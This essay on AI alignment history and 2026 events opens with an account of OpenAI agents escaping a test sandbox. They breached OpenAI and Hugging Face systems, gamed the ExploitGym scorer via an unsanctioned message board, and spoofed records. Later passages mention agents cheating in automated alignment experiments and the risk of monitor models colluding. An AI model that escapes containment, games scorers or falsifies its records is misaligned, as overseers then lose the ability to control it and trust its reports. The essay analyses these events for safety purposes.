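In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

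METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by three people. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test, ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents in separate environments then used an unsanctioned message board, and some spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

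The agents' goals matter for the early arguments. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. The investigators later concluded that their main aim was to understand how the scorer worked. On either account, they were pursuing a good result, not revenge or survival. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. At least one agent judged another's actions malicious and refused to join in.

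Omohundro's 2008 argument fits the incident well, since the agents sought access that wasn't mentioned in their task. The incident also resembles Yudkowsky's smile-maker, because the agents pursued the score instead of the skill it was meant to measure. Neither comparison depends on Löb's theorem or any other result in agent foundations.

The early picture of a single agent protecting itself fits less well. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The month before the break-in, METR (2026) reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

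There is also some support for critics who expected dangerous systems to fail first in ways people could survive. People stopped the agents, investigated and planned new controls. But people can learn from early failures only if they notice them. The behaviour had begun in May, according to CyberScoop (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

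OpenAI asked the outside team to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, August 2026), so the investigation left out the months when the behaviour developed. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep AI safe by reading agents' records, because those records may be false.

### Failures that people can measure

The best recent evidence for ordinary engineering is a study in which AI systems did the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about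 half an hour on one processor, and shared their results.

Chen and colleagues scored a method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean across several tests for each fault, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

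The agents reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise their own method. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults those ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not.

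In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on a set of behavioural audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Steinhardt, who saw safety as continuous with ordinary engineering, could have expected results like these. They fit less well with the view that safety research can make little progress until people understand good reasoning.

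But the study covers faults that people already know how to measure. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on its reward might manipulate the tests themselves. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no such measure. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents detect, and developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. Soares gave a similar reason for not leaving the foundations to a machine.

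In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave his impression that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, but that alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes. He considered dishonesty, vulnerability to attack and reward hacking still unsolved. He expected progress to come from many rounds of experiment rather than "one clever idea", with AI helping but unable to do the job alone.

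His most hopeful point was that models had shown no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor one another. He wrote this about four months before hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack. OpenAI (2026) maintains in its technical report that the monitoring it uses for released products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If that is right, developers may still be able to use models as monitors, but this now depends on the monitoring models not colluding with the agents they monitor.

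## Whether the work could be finished in time, and by whom

MIRI's early plan went beyond publishing a theory. In a video shown in 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a friendly AI, and that it would be his institute. At the October 2013 meeting on strategy, he told Karnofsky and the others that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", according to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website. The AI could come from outside "MIRI's basement", but only from a project far more focused on safety than any that then existed. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do research, and had little interest in influencing other developers.

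Muehlhauser was less committed to this. When he and Yudkowsky rewrote MIRI's mission statement in early 2013, they compromised by saying that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build the AI itself. Muehlhauser hoped that building it would never be necessary.

The schedule depends heavily on whether a group plans to build the AI itself or only publish ideas, which another developer would then need to adopt. To build it, the group has to complete the theory and turn it into a working general AI before anyone else builds one without the theory.

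Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote one of the replies in the online discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), defined success as "actually constructing an FAI", although he would also consider the work worthwhile if others picked it up. He thought people who planned only to lecture others would never confront the hardest problems. He also saw no reason to expect slow progress on a problem just because it was important, especially when so few people had tried. His questioner answered that he doubted success, not progress, and that getting 80% of the way would be no use if an unsafe AI arrived first.

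### Who would own the machine

Hibbard had attacked the political side of this plan ten years earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress produced would be unworkable. He also thought they were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle friendliness well.

Hibbard replied that the decision would not be up to researchers. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, so they would belong to companies and governments. Companies would give them the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. A researcher with better intentions might publish the crucial idea, sell it or develop it for an employer, but in each case a wealthy organisation would end up using it. Governments might also seize the work, as he said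 they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

Hibbard was right about who would own the leading systems, and their founders' intentions have proved a weak safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with safety as a stated purpose and are now in an intense commercial race. But Hibbard's remedy depends on regulators knowing what to require, and a law requiring an AI to serve everyone's interests does not solve the problem of specifying those interests.

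### What a small team cannot see

Wei Dai's objection would apply even to entirely well-meaning builders. Carl Shulman, then a paid researcher at MIRI, had written that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai asked how any team could reach such standards in philosophy. He argued that philosophers have made many advances but have settled almost no major problem. A friendly AI's design would contain many philosophical assumptions, and the AI might make some of them permanent.

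Dai feared that Yudkowsky would get an answer wrong and believe it was right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. If a design contains 20 philosophical mistakes and the team has a 95% chance of catching each one, it has only about a 36% chance of catching them all. The team will take any mistakes it misses for solved problems.

One commenter objected that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have solved it. Dai answered that those were mostly problems whose solutions could be checked by experiment or mathematical proof. Judging by the content of the replies, Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page once the confusion was gone. He also thought that most philosophers worked so differently from him that their failures were little evidence about his chances. Dai pointed out that the answer to P versus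 NP would fit in a single bit. Dai had also found holes in Yudkowsky's proposed solution to metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

Dai had the stronger argument in this exchange, because the people who first proposed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory were also able and original, and they missed problems that others found later.

Another participant doubted that builders needed to settle these questions, because an AI might aim for whatever people would choose after thinking longer, or simply leave people in control so they could keep thinking. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, and it would be surprising if they all depended on the same unsolved problem. Dai answered that while careful developers worked out how to stay in control of each new kind of AI, competitors with simpler aims would already be using it, and would gain a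 larger share of the future each time.

In 2025 Dai argued again that a small team racing to build a friendly AI would face safety problems it could not recognise. One commenter, who thought that nobody should build a general AI, objected that this argument proved too much. Many amateurs wrongly trust ciphers they invented, he said, but an expert can still know that a system is secure against a stated class of attacks, provided certain mathematical conjectures are true. This is a good reply about the mathematical parts of a design, but it is less convincing about the philosophical parts, because nobody has a list of the ways a theory of human values can go wrong.

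### A plan that fails gracefully

In 2026 Richard Ngo offered a different defence of MIRI's plan. He argued that its first step was to understand agents, whereas other projects spent large sums on machines that nobody understood. Failure at that step would not produce a dangerous machine, and success would teach MIRI much more about agents before it had to decide on the next step.

Dai was not persuaded that MIRI would have waited. He did not remember MIRI clearly withdrawing its 2013 plan until much later. He also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards general AI.

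Ngo's defence fits what happened, since MIRI never built a powerful AI and did little direct damage by failing. But it doesn't address Dai's original fear, which was about a team that believed it had succeeded. The theory could also have done harm by helping others build more capable systems, and several readers asked Ngo what insight into agents would help with safety but not with capability. He admitted that he still had to explain why he expected the balance to favour safety.

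### MIRI's verdicts on its own work

By 2017 MIRI was planning for a more limited AI. It wanted a careful project to build one just capable enough to end the period in which others could destroy the world by building an unsafe AI. MIRI's researchers called such an intervention a "pivotal act". It would give people time to think about the long-term future, but critics noted that it might take power away from governments.

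MIRI also began a new line of research that relied much more on engineering. It hired programmers and looked for an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, using methods designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, because ideas that made agents less confusing might also make AI more powerful. The worry was reasonable, but outsiders could no longer judge most of the work, two years after Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been able to read some of it.

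In December 2020 Soares reported that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI repeated this verdict in its January 2024 strategy update. The agent foundations team carried on in 2021 and 2022, but it stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

The 2024 update was more pessimistic about the whole field. MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would make enough progress on alignment in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until general AI and a mean of 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. But the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore made policy and communication its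 priorities, and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people.

Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter that spring, announced a new team to study the technical side of regulation. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, supported some policy work but disagreed with the overall choice. She thought research was MIRI's greatest strength in the longer run, and that regulators particularly lacked well-founded technical arguments and safety standards. The agent foundations team left MIRI later in 2024.

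In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and MIRI drafted an international treaty to go with it. MIRI had once dismissed regulation as unworkable but was now relying on it, as Hibbard had urged 22 years before. But Hibbard wanted governments to control the values that companies put into AI, while MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence.

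### Insoluble, or not soluble in time

According to MIRI's update, both Yudkowsky and Soares think people should stop attempting alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather humanity first enhanced its abilities, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and left the problem to the more capable people who resulted. Dai had long argued for something similar. MIRI's leaders did not conclude that alignment is impossible, and MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

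Their pessimism is therefore about whether the theory can be finished in the time people have. A halt could provide enough time if the theory is merely slow to develop, but extra time would be useless if a theorem showed it to be impossible.

A commenter on the update thought MIRI had given up too soon. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, because they were sure that something must be absolutely at rest. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter wanted more people with less similar ideas, and worried that widespread hopelessness would discourage them.

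Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough estimate of how much adding people or time might help. Suppose again that people have already spent 100 researcher-years on the theory, and that it might need anything up to 100,000.

| What happens next | Further researcher-years | Chance of completing the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers work for 9 years | 90 | 9% |
| 10 researchers work for 39 years, because of a 30-year halt | 390 | 23% |
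| 100 researchers work for 9 years | 900 | 33% |

On these assumptions, hiring 90 more researchers helps more than a 30-year halt and is much easier to arrange. But the model treats ten people working for a year as equal to one person working for ten. In 2013 Yudkowsky described the task as probably "highly serial", meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. If he was right, new researchers would add less than the table indicates and a halt would be worth more. Whether the work is serial is one of the main points on which the case for MIRI's present strategy depends, and nobody has good evidence about it.

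### Ngo's retrospective

In August 2026 Ngo published *What just happened?*, part of a series on how AI alignment had gone wrong over the previous decade. He had dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field, but had taken it up about two years earlier.

Ngo looked again at Christiano's term "prosaic AGI", which means a general AI built without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thinks events have supported Christiano's prediction that AI would develop this way. As he understands it, MIRI thought that nobody could align such a system, and so concluded that it had to build a different one. Christiano wanted to align prosaic AI without waiting for a theory of intelligence. Ngo thinks both overlooked a third option, which is to develop the theory and use it to align a network trained without it.

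This would make the job much shorter, because the theorists would not have to build a rival machine. It would also remove the danger Dai saw in a small team imposing its own philosophy on the world. But it requires a theory that applies to networks that were not designed to fit it, and Ngo presents this as a hope for future research.

Ngo also argues that safety researchers helped shorten the time available. At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. Christiano and others developed training on human approval, which later made ChatGPT easier to use. Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argued that faster progress now leaves fewer easy improvements for people to make in a rush later.

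Ngo cites one of OpenAI's own results against Christiano's first claim. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on approval to those from a model more than 100 times larger trained on examples. This is good evidence that the method made models more useful, but weaker evidence about how many years earlier powerful AI will arrive. Ngo is not confident that speeding up its arrival was bad for the world. He objects that people who set out to put safety ahead of capability did so much of the opposite.

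His readers disagreed about whether agent foundations had deserved more support. One had the impression that not much had come of it. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any such theory would have to rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. The most telling doubt came from a reader who had helped discover how programs can cooperate by proof. This reader loved the subject but saw little connection between it and the AI that companies are now developing.

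Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A field often looks hopelessly messy until somebody finds the right idea. Another reader said that people had not seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence, since only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying, while a vast effort had gone into improving neural networks.

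The funding supports the claim that few people tried. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI, and gave nearly $10 million to university groups working on AI safety and $30 million to OpenAI. Ngo blames excessive respect for prestige. The grant-makers had other reasons. One was that they thought the theory was unlikely to apply to real systems. The small effort makes the lack of a finished theory less surprising, but it isn't evidence that such a theory exists.

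### If machines do the mathematics

A MIRI research fellow, apparently Shulman, argued in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that AIs might do some of the remaining work. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build a general AI within 50 years, he wrote, then 100 to 500 AIs not much more capable than humans, running 1,200 times faster, should manage it in under a month. The speed alone would reduce 50 years to about 15 days. He suggested starting with small tasks that people could check, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a particular lemma.

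Dai doubted that the work would divide so neatly. He could imagine an AI that was excellent at technical problems but hopeless at philosophy, and that would therefore do more to speed up AI in general than to make AI safe.

Machines can now do much of what Shulman described. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, as it explained in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. By 7 October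 the manuscripts had been public for only a day, so mathematicians had hardly begun to check them.

Mathematicians had stated both of these problems precisely long before any AI worked on them. In agent foundations, much of the work is finding the right statement. MIRI itself separated "math problems" from "philosophy problems" in 2013, and the effect of AI on the schedule depends on how much of each remains. If the philosophy would take F years and the mathematics M years, and AI does the mathematics s times faster, the total is

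F + M/s

Suppose the theory needs another 30 years of work, half of it mathematics. An AI that does the mathematics 100 times faster than people would reduce the total to just over 15 years. One that does it a million times faster would save less than two more months. If only a fifth of the work is mathematics, even an infinitely fast AI would leave 24 years.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, which gives some reason for more hope. Researchers often learn that a definition is wrong by working out its consequences, as they did when a sensible-looking program took $5 instead of $10. An AI that found such consequences in an afternoon would let them try many more definitions. Some of the mathematics is already in a suitable form, because Duclaux and colleagues have put the theory of cooperation by proof into a language that a computer can check.

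A computer can check an AI's proofs, but people still have to decide whether the proofs start from the right definitions. The same AI also helps developers build more capable systems. The theory will be finished in time only if AI speeds up theoretical work more than it speeds up the development of the systems the theory is meant for.

### Who continues the work

The research goes on at a small scale. Members of MIRI's former agent foundations team have continued it as independent researchers. Demski is studying how one logical inductor might learn to trust another, and Ngo hopes to connect the theory with trained networks.

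MIRI still pays for a small amount of technical alignment research, but most of its staff and money now go elsewhere. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its central projection for 2026 was $8 million. Late in 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI planned to use the money mainly to hire people to explain the danger to the public and work out how governments could enforce a halt.
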